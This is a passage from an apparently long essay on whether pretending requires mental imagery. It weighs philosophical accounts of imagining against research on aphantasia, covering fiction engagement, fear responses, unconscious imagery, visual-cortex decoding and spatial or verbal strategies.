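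Van Leeuwen also thinks that the theory leaves out the time it takes to imagine something. Ana may stand there for several seconds after reading the card, before she has judged what to do, and the theory needs to explain her attitude to being a bodybuilder during that time. Langland-Hassan says that she would be asking herself a question, which brings to mind whatever she knows about the subject. People often do this without imagining anything. Someone who wonders whether she can hold a footrace beside a swimming pool asks herself whether the rules allow it, remembers the sign against running, and concludes that they don't. Langland-Hassan concedes that he should have listed the ability to ask oneself questions among his ingredients from the start, so strictly speaking pretending isn't only belief, desire and intention.

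The extra ingredient works well for Ana, who can ask herself what bodybuilders do without entertaining the thought that she is one. The aeroplane engine is a harder case, because the question there is what would happen if an engine landed in the garden. Van Leeuwen finds it puzzling that anyone could understand such a question without supposing what it describes. If holding the question in mind is the same as supposing that the engine has landed, then Langland-Hassan has brought back a modest version of the special attitude under another name. Imagery would still not be necessary, because people can ask themselves a question with or without a mental picture.

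### Chatting dice

Chasid (2025), in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, challenges the reduction of imagining to other attitudes with a case that involves no game or plan. You come across a pair of dice in a drawer and find yourself imagining that they are chatting with each other. If this were a judgment, it would be correct or incorrect, and you would have had some reason for it. You would feel some strain if it clashed with your other beliefs, and you could report what you had judged. Chasid finds none of this in the case of the dice. Nor need you have judged that dice could chat, since you might well say that they couldn't if asked. Children imagine flying pigs even though they say flying pigs are impossible. You also need not want the dice to chat.

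Images don't help with this problem. A referee suggested to Chasid that someone who pictures the dice might be judging that this is what chatting dice would look like. Chasid answers that people also find themselves imagining things that no image could capture, for example that a week in Fiji is only five days long.

This seems a strong objection to explaining all imagining by beliefs and desires, but most of it doesn't apply to pretending. A boy who pretends to be a flying pig needs to know what pigs are like and what flying things do, but he needn't think a flying pig is possible. Chasid allows that pretending may not, or may not always, require a distinct state of imagining, and he thinks a "local" reduction of such cases deserves further study. He also accepts Langland-Hassan's account of images for the sake of argument, so his objection doesn't give imagery a larger part in pretending.

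Still, unbidden thoughts can start a game. If you pick up the dice and give them squeaky voices, you are pretending, probably because the thought that they were chatting came to you first. Langland-Hassan can explain what you do once you have decided to make them talk, but he also needs to explain the thought that led to the decision. Even if he can't, that thought would only be the cause of this particular game, and your nephew could join in without it because you asked him to.

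Chasid's other argument is about fiction. In David Fincher's film *The Game*, Nicholas Van Orton appears to shoot his brother dead, and a later scene reveals that the brother is alive. People who watch the film again know this but are still dismayed by the shooting. Chasid argues that their dismay can't come from believing that the brother has died in the story, since they know he hasn't. Nor can it come from believing that the film is presenting him as dead at this point and wishing that it weren't, because then a change to the scene should relieve them, and what actually relieves them is the later revelation. Langland-Hassan appeals to norms of engaging with fiction, which call for the same feelings that a similar real event would. Chasid replies that unbidden imaginings also stir feelings, and no such norms apply to them.

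The same difficulty can arise in pretending. Children playing shipwreck for the tenth time know that the lifeboat always comes, but they may still be frightened when the ship goes down. Their beliefs and desires explain why they scramble onto the sofa, but don't obviously explain their fear. Imagery might explain it, if Van Leeuwen is right that images stir emotions along the same pathways as perception. A girl's judgment about what sinking would be like could contain an image of black water closing over her, and the image could frighten her even if she was sure the lifeboat would come. Langland-Hassan could say this without adding a special attitude, since he already allows images inside judgments. But imagery wouldn't answer Chasid in every case. Readers who return to *The Lord of the Rings* can imagine again that the wizard Saruman is good, although they know he isn't, and a good wizard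 looks no different from an evil one who hides it. If imagery does explain the fear in the shipwreck game, a child without imagery should be able to play as well as her friends but with less fear, unless something other than an image can frighten her in the same way.

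## Do people with aphantasia pretend and engage with fiction?

If Langland-Hassan is right, a girl who has never had a mental image can still play shipwreck with her friends, though the sinking may frighten her less, whereas the two-premise argument implies that she can't play it at all. People with aphantasia report that they can't form visual images at will, so they are the obvious ones to ask. Psychologists have asked them a good deal about reading, remembering and dreaming, but hardly anything about pretending.

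### Who has aphantasia?

In the 1880s Francis Galton asked people to rate the brightness, definition and colouring of their mental image of that morning's breakfast table, and found that some could not visualise it. Hardly anyone followed this up until 2015, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition aphantasia. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* (Milton, Fulford and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 14,000 people then emailed the researchers, most of them to say they had never been able to visualise.

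The usual test is the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ). For each of its 16 items, the person tries to picture something and rates the result from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as seeing). Totals run from 16 to 80.

Researchers disagree about how low a score must be to count as aphantasia. Many set the cutoff at 32, while others set it at 25, 23 or 16. Someone who gives every item a 2 has a poor image every time, but her total of 32 counts as aphantasia by the most common standard. If she pretends, that is no evidence against premise B, because she may be using her poor images to do it. Only people who score 16 claim to have no visual images, and they are rarer. Digard, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible variations*, put the overall prevalence of aphantasia at about 3.9 per cent, but they also cite surveys of 3,049 and 9,063 people in which only about 1 per cent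 scored 16.

Even a score of 16 does not rule out all mental imagery, because the questionnaire covers only visual images that people form on purpose while awake. Digard and colleagues surveyed 6,436 volunteers who thought their imagery was either faint or unusually vivid. Half of them scored 16, and about 61 per cent of that half reported having images in their dreams.

Many people with aphantasia have imagery in other senses. Digard and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Dawes and colleagues, in which two groups of people with aphantasia, of 964 and 1,148 people, rated their imagery in seven senses, including touch, hearing and the feel of their own movements. About 24 per cent of each group had no imagery in any sense. Another 30 to 32 per cent had no visual imagery but had imagery in all the other senses, and between 24 and 36 per cent had weak visual imagery and ordinary imagery in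 the other senses. The rest had weak imagery in every sense. So more than half of each group could presumably imagine the sound of a telephone ringing or its weight in their hand, even if they couldn't picture it.

Digard and colleagues found a higher figure for global aphantasia, which means having little or no imagery in most or all of the senses. Of the volunteers who scored 16, 46 per cent said that all their other senses were affected. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Digard's volunteers could count a sense as affected if its imagery was faint rather than absent. If the volunteers were typical of people with their score, about one person in 200 has no visual images and little or no imagery in any other sense. Studying how these people pretend would really test the argument, but most studies of aphantasia don't report their results separately.

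Digard and colleagues also looked for subtypes, using a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Among 3,883 volunteers with very low scores, they found three groups. People with "global aphantasia" had little imagery in any sense but few other difficulties. Those with "non-global aphantasia" kept some imagery in other senses and often had visual dreams. People with "aphantasia +" also had trouble remembering their own past, recognising faces and finding their way. The boundaries between these groups are blurry, since the method could place only 63 per cent of the volunteers with confidence. But the last group is a reason for caution, because if some people with aphantasia did badly at charades, the cause might be poor memory rather than a lack of imagery.

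Some people lose their imagery after a brain injury or illness, but most people with aphantasia say they have never had any. These lifelong cases are the important ones for testing the idea that children need imagery to learn to pretend.

### Reading a story without seeing it

Reading fiction isn't pretending, but it involves engaging at length with things one doesn't believe. In *The role of visual imagery in story reading*, Speed, Eekhof and Mak (2024) had 47 people with aphantasia and 51 matched controls read the same short story. The readers with aphantasia were less absorbed in it, less emotionally engaged and less sympathetic towards the characters than the controls, but they liked the story just as much.

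The story was Peter Orner's "My Dead", which the researchers chose because it is descriptive. Dolan (2024), in *New aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery*, adds that the readers with aphantasia paid less attention to the scenery and to what the characters did, but both groups remembered the story equally well. The two groups also read about the same number of books a year and liked similar genres, including fantasy and science fiction. The main difference in their habits was that people with aphantasia took in more stories through television, films and video games.

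Speed's readers with aphantasia felt less than other people did, but there is no sign that they felt nothing. They should have felt nothing if, as a defender of premise B would say, people who read without images are only supposing. It would also be odd for anyone to keep choosing fantasy novels if reading them were like supposing that snakes are mammals. By Kind's own test of feeling, at least some of these readers seem to have been imagining.

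The participants may still have used some imagery, though. Dolan reports the researchers' concern that some participants may have had aphantasia in every sense and others only in some. A reader who can't picture a character may still imagine hearing his voice. The study is therefore good evidence that people can follow and enjoy fiction without visual images, or with very poor ones, but it doesn't show whether they could do so without any imagery.

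Recruitment is also a problem. The researchers found participants online, in places such as Reddit and Facebook where people with aphantasia gather, so many must have already known they had it. Someone who has recently learned that other readers see something like a film in their heads may rate her own absorption low by comparison. Aphantasia Network's *How Growing Up With Aphantasia Impacted My Relationship With Reading* is a personal account by the child of an editor and a literary agent, who seems to have made this comparison early in life. The family loved books, but the writer never "lived in" their worlds as the others described doing, and now thinks aphantasia is at least part of the reason. That may be right, but children of enthusiastic readers can fail to enjoy reading for many reasons.

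The conference abstract *The Role of Visual Imagery in Story Reading* (Mak, Speed and Eekhof) reports initial support for the view that visual imagery is "critical" to becoming absorbed in a story. The results don't support so strong a claim, because lower average absorption among people with less imagery shows only that imagery, or something that goes with it, helps, not that nobody can be absorbed without it. *Latent Profiles of Visual Imagery* (Williams and Suggate, 2024) sorted 287 adults by the vividness of their imagery, and even those with the least vivid imagery reported moderate to high absorption and enjoyment when they read.

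Researchers can avoid relying entirely on ratings by tracking people's eyes as they read. In *Aphantasia modulates immersion experience but not eye fixation patterns during story reading*, Kawaguchi, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues did this with eight people with aphantasia and 20 controls, who read two short stories rich in imagery. The groups differed in how immersed they felt but not in where their eyes rested. With only eight people with aphantasia, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in eye movements. But the result fits the idea that people with and without aphantasia take in a text in much the same way and differ mainly in what it's like for them.

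### Are people with aphantasia less afraid?

The fear in the shipwreck game suggests a more specific prediction. Van Leeuwen thinks mental images stir emotions along the same pathways as perception. If he is right, frightening stories should affect people who don't form images less than other people, while frightening sights should affect everyone.

Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. According to Neuroscience News' *I Ain't Afraid of No Ghosts*, participants read about situations such as falling off a cliff or sitting in a plane that is about to crash. Skin conductance stayed flat in people with aphantasia as they read these stories. But frightening pictures affected them about as much as other people, so they didn't simply have a weak fear response.

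This is the best evidence so far that visual imagery contributes to people's feelings about things that aren't happening, and it fits the prediction about the shipwreck game well. But part of the difference may come from the mental effort of forming images. In *Seeing Is Feeling*, Abdelrahman, Melcher and Ripollés (2025) played emotional story excerpts, some as audio and some as video, to 25 people with aphantasia and 25 controls. The controls' hearts beat faster during the audio than during the video, while the hearts of people with aphantasia beat at about the same rate during both. The researchers attributed the faster heartbeat to the effort of forming images, not to emotion. Mental effort can also make people sweat, which is what Wicken and colleagues measured.

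When Abdelrahman and colleagues asked people how engaged they were, those with aphantasia did report less emotional engagement, though not less intellectual engagement. Speed and colleagues found something similar with a written story, so their result is less likely to have depended on that particular text. People with and without aphantasia both found the videos more engaging than the audio, which is relevant to pretending because a child at play also has something to look at.

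*The heart's eye*, a 2025 study of romantic imagery, extends the finding to a pleasant emotion. It reports that people with vivid imagery had a faster heartbeat while they imagined an affectionate encounter, whereas people with aphantasia stayed physiologically calm. This result is harder to interpret than Wicken's. Anyone can read a story about a cliff, but if the task is to form an image, people with aphantasia can't do it, and perhaps they stayed calm only for that reason.

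Thinking about something frightening can also change how afraid a person is, even without a mental image. Therapists often ask anxious patients to imagine what they fear until the fear fades. Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, tested whether this works because patients picture the feared thing or because they think about it. They compared people with aphantasia with ordinary controls and with a group in whom they simulated aphantasia, and concluded that thinking about it is enough to reduce fear. This finding doesn't show that thought alone can also cause fear. A girl without imagery might reassure herself with the thought that the lifeboat is coming, even if the thought of going under never frightened her much.

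### Beaches, museums and markets

Unlike readers and listeners, who have an author to tell them what happens, people who pretend often have to make it up. Milton and colleagues come closer to testing this. They use "visualization" for calling up an image of a particular thing, such as an apple, and "imagination" for representing a whole possible or future scene or event, such as the next party you will go to. They tested 24 people with aphantasia, 20 with average imagery and 25 with hyperphantasia, which is exceptionally vivid imagery.

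The participants had to imagine being on a tropical beach, in the main hall of a museum and in a busy street market, and describe each scene in as much detail as they could. They also described three events that might soon happen to them, such as a meeting with a friend. The researchers told them to create something new rather than describe a memory. People with hyperphantasia did better at imagining than people with average imagery, who did better than people with aphantasia, although the three groups did equally well on standard memory tests.

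The way the scenes were scored makes it hard to judge whether people with aphantasia have less imagination. Each scene could earn up to 54 points. Up to 28 were for details of where things were, what was there, how it looked or sounded, or what people did and felt. Up to eight more came from the participants' own ratings, including four for how clear the scene was to them, with the lowest rating for people who "couldn't really see anything". The last 18 depended on how vivid a picture the description gave the scorer. So as many as 22 of the 54 points depended on mental pictures, either the participant's or the scorer's. Milton and colleagues had left out one standard measure because it asks people to describe their images, which people with aphantasia could hardly do, and it would have been fairer to leave out the clarity rating too.

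The details, particularly those about what people did and felt, would be the best part of the score to examine. If a woman with aphantasia describes a market where two traders are quarrelling over a stolen melon, she has thought of something unreal and elaborated it, whether or not she can say what colour the awning was. In Langland-Hassan's terms, she has A-imagined the market. Kind would have to say that she had only supposed it, even though inventing a good quarrel takes skill, which Kind thinks is one of the things that distinguish imagining from supposing.

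People with aphantasia often say they have plenty of imagination. In *Behind a dark curtain*, Digard, Schul and Zeman analysed what 52 adults with aphantasia had written about their lives, including unprompted emails to the researchers. All but four of the 52 had scored 16 on the VVIQ. One claimed to have "a vivid imagination" and to be able to make up stories, but without seeing anything. Others enjoyed novels, drew, designed things or made music. One found aphantasia useful in meditation because it made "space, nothingness" easy to imagine. This is similar to Gregory's example of imagining that nothing has any secret desires, since an image would contribute little in either case.

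Many respondents could only say that they "just know" when they tried to explain how they did things for which other people use images. Some suspected that they had images they couldn't access. Many found it hard to imagine the future as well as to relive the past, and described themselves as living in the present. The respondents had chosen to write in, so people with strong feelings about the subject are probably over-represented.

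A sceptic might object that "a vivid imagination" only means inventiveness here, much as a defender of images can say that Ryle's children are being imaginative without exercising their imaginations. This objection is less convincing for someone who makes up stories, because she has to keep track of what is true in the story, work out what her characters would do next and notice when something doesn't fit. Nichols and Stich's Possible World Box is supposed to make these things possible.

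Digard and colleagues' larger survey suggests that imagery makes some creative work more attractive or easier. Volunteers with the lowest VVIQ scores were less likely than the others to work in the arts, media or sport. But about 11 per cent of them did, and many people choose careers for reasons that have little to do with their abilities.

### Is imagery for other people?

*Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, by Zeman, Digard and colleagues, is a reply to Balaban and Ullman that includes a suggestion that could matter for children who play together. Balaban and Ullman compare the brain with the software behind a video game, in which one part works out how objects move and another part draws them. They think that people with aphantasia have the part that works out movement but not the part that draws. This would explain why people with aphantasia can do so many tasks that seem to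 call for imagery, such as remembering where things are or rotating shapes in their minds. It also raises the question of what the drawing is for.

Zeman and colleagues think mental imagery may help people understand and share experiences. They point out that people with aphantasia tend to remember their own lives as a set of facts, with little sense of reliving them. On average, people with aphantasia are also slower to recognise emotions in others and feel less empathy when they hear about an accident, such as a friend's fall down the stairs. Aphantasia is also associated with autism and with alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Zeman and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis worth exploring, and say that fully intact imagery is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy. They also mention many creative artists with aphantasia.

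If they are right, a child without imagery might find make-believe with others less rewarding. But any such effect is probably small. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, people with stronger imagery feel more empathy for people they read or hear about, but not for people they see in pictures. Children can usually see their playmates. When a boy clutches the arm of the sofa and shouts that he is drowning, his sister doesn't need to picture his face to know that he wants her to rescue him.

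*The Linear Relationship Between Visual Imagery and Alexithymia* (Delem, 2026) pooled the results of five studies with 1,478 participants. The 147 who had no visual images were no more alexithymic than people with typical imagery, so a lack of images can't by itself be what makes people bad at identifying their feelings. Researchers who use a generous cut-off, and put everyone who scored 32 or less into one group, could wrongly attribute to missing images a difficulty that mostly affects people with weak imagery.

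### What is known about pretending?

Researchers don't seem to have run a controlled study of how people with aphantasia pretend, whether as children, on stage or in role-playing games, but there are occasional anecdotes. Mary Wathen, a solicitor with two young children, told reporters, "I struggle to fully immerse myself in role-play with my children." According to Neuroscience News, she took this frustration as a sign that she had aphantasia because she found everything else she did with them so fulfilling.

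Her remark sounds a lot like what Speed's readers reported. She says that she can't lose herself in playing a shopkeeper or a dragon, not that she can't play one. We would expect this if imagery enriches pretending but isn't necessary for it. But plenty of parents with vivid imagery also find it hard to stay immersed when they play the same game over and over, and we can't infer from her experience as an adult how she played when she was four.

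Studies of how people with aphantasia engage with fiction can't show how well they pretend, because reading a story and acting one out make different demands. A reader can sit still and let the author decide what happens. A girl running a pretend café has to decide what is on the menu and carry the order across the room, but she also has help that the reader lacks, such as a real tray and a brother who keeps asking for cake. She could be very good at running the café and still have trouble losing herself in a book. Someone else might read happily without images but struggle to pour tea from a pot that isn't there.

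A better reason to think that people with aphantasia can pretend is that parents and teachers would surely have noticed if they couldn't. If about one person in 200 has little or no imagery in any of the senses, a primary school with 400 pupils will have about two such children. Doctors also ask about pretend play when they check toddlers for autism. Yet hardly anyone studied aphantasia for more than a century after Galton, and most of the adults in *Behind a dark curtain* had grown up thinking that to "picture" something was a figure of speech. It is hard to believe that they had also been unable to join in pretend games as children without anyone remarking on it.

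This argument only counts against a complete inability to pretend, because a child who pretended rarely, or mostly by copying her friends, might attract no attention. Since aphantasia is associated with autism, and some autistic children pretend less than others, parents may also have noticed a few cases and attributed them to autism alone. The argument is still quite strong against the claim that visual imagery is part of what pretending is, because that claim implies that none of these children ever pretended. It is somewhat weaker against the claim that children need imagery to learn to pretend, because adults who say their aphantasia is lifelong can't be sure they had no images when they were two. A few adults in *Behind a dark curtain* suspected that they had lost their imagery through early trauma.

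Children who have been blind from birth have presumably never had a visual image, so if they pretend, pretending doesn't require visual imagery. But they can have images of sounds, textures and movements, so their pretending doesn't settle whether some other kind of imagery is required. A blind girl who holds a banana to her ear and says hello to her father, for example, may be imagining the sound of his voice.

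None of this shows how well people with aphantasia pretend, which is what Van Leeuwen's theory is about. He thinks images guide pretenders' movements, so images of position and of the body matter most to his theory. Reading a sentence about a hand movement, such as pulling out a hair, can make the reader's own muscles readier to move, which researchers can measure by stimulating the brain and recording the muscles' response. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports that people with aphantasia didn't show this effect. If they also can't rehearse a movement in imagination, Van Leeuwen's theory predicts that they will be clumsy when they mime.

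But some people with aphantasia probably have other resources. In a 2025 study that Digard and colleagues summarise, Delem and colleagues compared the mental strategies of 45 people with aphantasia and 51 people with typical imagery. Some of those with aphantasia had ordinary or even good spatial imagery and imagery in other senses. Others had little imagery of any kind and relied on words. People with good spatial imagery could presumably stroke an imaginary cat as it walked along the back of a sofa, because they could keep track of where it was. Those who relied on words might have to tell themselves where the cat was, which might make their hand movements lag slightly.

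Researchers could easily test this by asking adults who report no imagery in any of the senses to act out a restaurant scene, as Nichols and Stich's students did, both with and without a real pad and tray. The study would need a comparison group matched for autism and memory, and judges who didn't know who had aphantasia. If imagery only makes pretending more absorbing, the judges should see little difference between the groups, though the actors with aphantasia might enjoy it less. If Van Leeuwen is right that imagery guides pretenders' movements, the groups should differ only when they act without the props.

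Children would be harder to study, because a two-year-old can't complete the VVIQ. But aphantasia runs in families. Digard and colleagues estimate that siblings of people who score 16 are about 13 times as likely as other people to score 16, which would mean that roughly one in ten of them do. Researchers could film toddlers at play who have older siblings with aphantasia, and give them the questionnaire ten or fifteen years later. They could then check the films to see whether the children who turned out to have no mental images had ever pretended, for example, that a banana was a phone.

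## Could people with aphantasia be using imagery they do not report?

Suppose researchers ran the restaurant study and found that adults who report no imagery act out the scene as well as anyone else. Someone who thinks pretending requires imagery could reply that these people have mental images but don't know it. This reply is somewhat plausible, because people with aphantasia also do well on many of the tasks that psychologists use to study imagery.

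*Unconscious mental imagery* by Nanay describes a 2018 experiment in which Jacobs and colleagues tested a 31-year-old PhD student. She scored 16 on the VVIQ, while the control group averaged 61.1. On each trial she read the name of a shape, such as a diamond, and then either saw the shape framed by four dots or had to imagine it there. After four seconds another dot appeared, and she had to judge whether it fell inside the shape. The controls were right 90 per cent of the time when they had seen the shape and 89 per cent when they had only imagined it. She did about 3 per cent worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

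One person can't show much, but studies of larger groups have found similar results. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) draws on a 2022 study in which Pounder and colleagues compared people who scored 25 or less with people who scored at least 35. The two groups were equally accurate at mental rotation, and both took longer when the angle between the shapes was greater, though people who scored 16 were slower. Knight and colleagues tried to design a task that was harder to do without imagery. They showed people a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern so that nobody had time to put it into words, and asked for the angle of the stripes nine seconds later. On half of the trials, people also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the delay. Those who scored 16 did as well as everyone else.

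People with aphantasia do clearly differ from other people on some physical measures, though. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright. Kay and colleagues found that this doesn't happen in people with aphantasia, although their pupils did widen when they had more items to imagine, which suggests that they were trying. Together with the flat skin conductance that Wicken and colleagues recorded during frightening stories, this makes it unlikely that people with aphantasia have ordinary images and merely describe them oddly. Phillips reports that he has no visual images but can imagine sounds fairly vividly, so he can compare the two.

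### Is the imagery unconscious?

Nanay thinks the PhD student used imagery to place the diamond between the dots, as the controls did, but that hers was unconscious. Michel, Morales and colleagues defend a similar view in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*. People with blindsight say they can't see something, but often guess right when they have to say what it is. Perhaps people with aphantasia likewise have information in the form of images and can use it without experiencing it. This might also explain why they give fewer details when they describe their past or make up a scene. Someone who doesn't feel she knows what colour the awning was won't mention it, but may still choose correctly if an experimenter offers her two colours.

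The main difficulty for this explanation comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and one dominates. Imagining something red beforehand normally makes a red picture more likely to dominate. Keogh and Pearson asked 15 people with aphantasia to imagine red or green lines for six seconds and found no such effect. If people with aphantasia can use unconscious images to place a diamond between four dots, we would expect those images to affect binocular rivalry too.

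Nanay replies that these people were trying to form images. In the experiment by Kwok and colleagues that he relies on, people were trying *not* to imagine a coloured object, but the object still influenced what they saw. So involuntary imagery might influence rivalry in aphantasia even if voluntary imagery doesn't. Blomkvist (2022), in *Aphantasia*, objects that the PhD student was also trying to form an image. If people with aphantasia have no voluntary imagery of any kind, then she had none either, and Nanay can no longer use her case as his best example.

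Phillips thinks this misreads Nanay, who says only that voluntary unconscious imagery doesn't influence rivalry, not that nobody with aphantasia has such imagery. That reading removes the contradiction, but Nanay still gives no reason why voluntary unconscious imagery shouldn't influence rivalry when voluntary *conscious* imagery does.

Michel and colleagues suggest instead that the participants may not have followed the instructions. Forming an image on request can feel impossible to them, and nobody rewarded them for trying. But reading a frightening story doesn't require trying to form images. Phillips points out in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that Wicken and colleagues excluded trials in which people hadn't properly understood the story, so those who stayed calm had understood it. It is also hard to explain why participants' pupils widened with the number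 of items if they weren't trying.

Nanay gives other evidence that imagery can be unconscious, including stroke patients who, when they visualise a familiar scene, describe one side in far less detail than the other. He argues that their visual cortex is active for both sides. These patients have damage to regions that control attention, so even if he is right, their cases show at most that unconscious imagery is possible, not that people with aphantasia have it.

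### Decoding the visual cortex

Nanay proposed a more direct test. If the PhD student had an unconscious image of a diamond, researchers should be able to find a diamond-shaped pattern of activity in her early visual cortex.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, tested 16 people with aphantasia and a control group. They confirmed the aphantasia with both the VVIQ and binocular rivalry. In the scanner, participants either looked at coloured, striped patches or tried to imagine them, and the researchers trained a computer program to identify the patch from brain activity. The program identified what participants were trying to imagine equally well in both groups.

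The researchers then used cross-decoding to check whether trying to imagine a patch produced the same kind of activity as seeing one, training the program on one and testing it on the other. This worked for the controls. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, explained in Live Science's *People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring* that the two signals overlap so much that the program can confuse them. It didn't work for people with aphantasia. The brain also normally processes each half of the visual field in the opposite hemisphere, but in people with aphantasia the pattern appeared on the same side.

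Chang and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia have something related to imagery in their visual cortex, but that it contains less sensory information or contains it in a transformed form. In their reply, *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue that it is not unconscious imagery, because it lacks the perception-like pattern that imagery usually has.

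In *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, Blomkvist thinks that we still don't know whether people with aphantasia use imagery they don't report. If the signal represents something other than the stripes, it can't explain how they remember the stripes. If it represents the stripes in a different format from perception and conscious imagery, it is unclear why anyone should call it imagery, since philosophers and psychologists usually appeal to the format of images to explain how people do these tasks. She adds that one study can't refute a theory, and that only more data can resolve the stalemate.

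Her argument seems right, and it matters for premise B, which is about perception-like representation. A brain signal that a computer can use to identify what someone is thinking of need not resemble perception. A 2014 study that Phillips cites found that when blindfolded people merely hear different kinds of sound, their early visual cortex also shows distinguishable patterns.

Other experiments fit Nanay's view better. Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, asked people to remember pictures for a short time rather than to imagine them. They could reconstruct the remembered pictures from these signals equally well in people with strong and weak imagery, and a clearer signal went with more precise memory in both groups. Scholz (2024), in *The Visualizer's Fallacy*, reports that cross-decoding also worked in this case, when nobody had told the participants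 to visualise.

He also describes a study by Cabbai and colleagues in which people with aphantasia listened to sounds such as a dog barking. Their visual cortex carried information about the sounds. But when the researchers asked them to visualise what they heard, this information disappeared, whereas in other people it grew stronger. Cabbai and colleagues suggest that trying to form an image gets in the way.

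If that is right, researchers could miss imagery in pretenders by testing people only when they are trying to visualise. A child who hears her brother bark as he crawls across the carpet isn't usually trying to picture a dog, but she might have some visual representation of one that would vanish if a psychologist asked her to picture it. Scholz allowed for such involuntary imagery in 2024, but argues in *Mental imagery through the lens of aphantasia* (2025) that people with aphantasia have no unconscious imagery.

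### Knowing where without seeing what

Phillips thinks that people with aphantasia typically lack visual-object imagery, which represents how things look, including their colour and brightness, but keep spatial imagery. With spatial imagery, a person might imagine the layout of her kitchen without imagining the colour of the cupboards or even whether she is seeing or touching them.

This explains the mixed results better than unconscious imagery does. To rotate a shape in your mind, you have to represent its structure but not its colour. You have to represent colour to influence rivalry between red and green pictures, and brightness to make your pupils shrink. Representing only the layout of a cliff and someone falling off it probably won't make anyone sweat. People blind from birth can also do mental rotation, presumably by imagining how the shapes would feel.

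There is independent evidence that a person can have trouble with one of the two kinds of imagery but not the other. In 1985 Levine and colleagues described one patient with brain damage who had excellent spatial imagery but trouble imagining colours, faces and animals, and another with roughly the opposite problem. When Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory, those with aphantasia drew fewer objects than the controls but put them in the right places and made them the right size.

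Phillips argues that researchers have overlooked spatial imagery because the VVIQ measures only how closely an image resembles seeing. People with aphantasia score at least as well as controls on a different questionnaire about spatial imagery, and he takes this to show that their spatial imagery is conscious. This argument is less convincing than the rest of his case. One item on the questionnaire, quoted by Blomkvist, is "I am a good Tetris player", and another is about how easily a person can imagine and rotate geometric figures. Someone who could do these things without imagery might well agree with both.

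Phillips also uses "spatial" very broadly, to include imagery of touch, posture and movement, because the VVIQ misses those too. But some people with aphantasia report no imagery in any of the senses, so the only imagery they could be using is imagery that belongs to no particular sense. It isn't obvious that this is still imagery. Knowing that the fridge is to the left of the sink isn't imagery, and Phillips needs to explain how a completely abstract image of the kitchen differs from a lot of knowledge like that. He could point to mental rotation. If people take longer to mentally rotate a shape through a greater angle, they seem to be going through the intermediate positions, as they would if they watched it turn, whereas knowing a fact doesn't require going through intermediate positions.

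### Managing with words

Perhaps people with aphantasia have no hidden imagery and do the tasks in another way. Scholz thinks that people with imagery tend to overlook this possibility. They see an image of a shape turning when they rotate it mentally, so they conclude that anyone who does the task must have such an image too, even if it is unconscious. He calls this the visualizer's fallacy. His point also applies to pretending. Someone who always pictures a telephone when she pretends that a banana is one may find it hard to believe that anyone could pretend this without picturing a telephone.

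Park (2019), in *Why Successful Performance in Imagery Tasks Does Not Require the Manipulation*, describes a man known as MX, who lost his ability to visualise. MX listened to sentences that told him where to put letters in an imaginary grid, and then had to write the letters in the right squares. On average he got 6.8 right with no distraction, 4.7 while repeating "the" aloud, and 6.9 while tapping out a figure of eight. Tapping usually makes the task harder for people who picture the grid, and talking makes it harder for people who rely on words, so MX was probably relying on words.

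Park also notes that MX didn't take steadily longer to compare two shapes as the angle between them grew, which suggests that he was matching their features instead of rotating them mentally. But Phillips cites a later experiment in which MX had to rotate letters mentally. His response times were similar to other people's, and his brain's electrical activity included a signal that usually accompanies mental rotation. Apparently the same man used words for one task and something more like spatial imagery for another. So we should be careful about inferring how people with aphantasia pretend from how they do a laboratory task.

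Some of the strategies that Scholz lists, along with verbal labels and general knowledge, are forms of imagery: spatial imagery and motor imagery, which is imagery of one's own movements. When researchers asked people to count the windows in their homes without looking, one person with aphantasia described flying through the house and checking each room for the "idea" of a window. Scholz can say that she had no visual image, but she seems to have had imagery in the broader sense that premise B uses. If so, he and Phillips disagree less than they appear to.

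Nanay thinks that language always brings imagery with it. If he is right, even a purely verbal strategy would involve images. Studies of how people with aphantasia process language offer him little support. Reading about a hand movement didn't make their muscles readier to move, as it does in other people, even though they presumably understood the sentence. In a study by Liu and Bartolomeo, people heard the names of two things, such as a beaver and a fox, and a word such as "long", and had to compare them. Those with aphantasia were about as accurate as controls but slower on most topics, though not on spatial relations. They may have been recalling facts that other people read off an image. None of these results rules out faint imagery in the visual cortex, but Nanay can't simply assume that it comes with every sentence.

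### A problem with memory or with attitude?

Many people with aphantasia also recall few details of their own past and have trouble imagining their future, so Blomkvist thinks it was a mistake to treat aphantasia as a problem with imagery alone. She explains it by a fault in episodic memory, the system people use to recall particular events in their lives. *Missing images*, a 2025 paper, notes that people with aphantasia leave out details of time, place and emotion as well as visual details.

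On Blomkvist's theory, the same system constructs memories and imaginings from stored elements. Someone who imagines riding an elephant for the first time might retrieve what an elephant looked like at the zoo and combine it with her general knowledge of riding. Each sense has its own retrieval process, and so does spatial information. If only the visual process fails, she can't picture the elephant but can still imagine its smell. If the processes for all the senses fail, she has global aphantasia, though she may still know where the elephant's head is in relation to its tail.

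Michel and colleagues doubt that the memory problems are real, since people may leave out details they aren't sure of. Phillips takes this possibility seriously too. The people with aphantasia who drew the rooms also drew fewer objects that had *not* been in the photograph, as one would expect if they were being cautious. But *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes a brain-imaging study in which the hippocampus, a region important for episodic memory, was less active in people with aphantasia when they recalled their past. Caution doesn't obviously explain this difference, though a different way of remembering might.

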